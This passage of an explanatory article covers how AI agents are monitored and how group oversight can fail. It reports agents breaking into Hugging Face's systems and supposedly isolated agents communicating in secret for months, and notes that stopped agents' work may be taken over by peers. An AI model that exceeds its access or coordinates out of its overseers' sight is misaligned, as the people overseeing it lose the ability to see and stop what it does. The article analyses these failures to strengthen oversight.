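AI does most of the monitoring. According to OpenAI, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. This takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Nadella accepts that models can check one another, but warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", in which one model that nobody fully understands watches another. OpenAI's design partly addresses this concern because ordinary software carries out any order to stop, though a model may still wrongly decide that a job is safe.

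### Agents that communicate with one another

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they had worked together for months without OpenAI's employees knowing.

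A design with one supervisor relies on the subordinates not coordinating separately. The crew of a Buk command post knows what its six launchers are doing largely because their reports and orders pass through it. Six agents have six links to their supervisor and 15 possible links with each other. For 1,000 agents, the figures are 1,000 and 499,500. A supervisor who reads only the agents' reports could miss nearly all of their communication.

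Somebody had to look at the group's activity as a whole to see this, and better rules for each agent would not have been enough. Fortune reported that, after the break-in, OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads", and had since expanded the monitoring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that paying close attention to agents' records is a basic part of monitoring.

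Forbidding all contact between agents would also have a drawback, because an agent that has lost its supervisor might be able to pass a question through another agent. When a Patriot battery lacked its usual links in 2003, its crew could still reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery. Relaying a question this way is useful if the supervisor can read the exchange and the answer comes from a person or system with the authority to give it. The second agent should not be able to approve the request itself, or two agents without a supervisor could authorise each other.

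A halt order also has to cover every agent working on the task. If a supervisor stops one of six agents, the other five may take over its work, as they would if it had crashed. Control Room can help because it tracks research jobs centrally, but the people or monitors using it have to know which jobs belong together.
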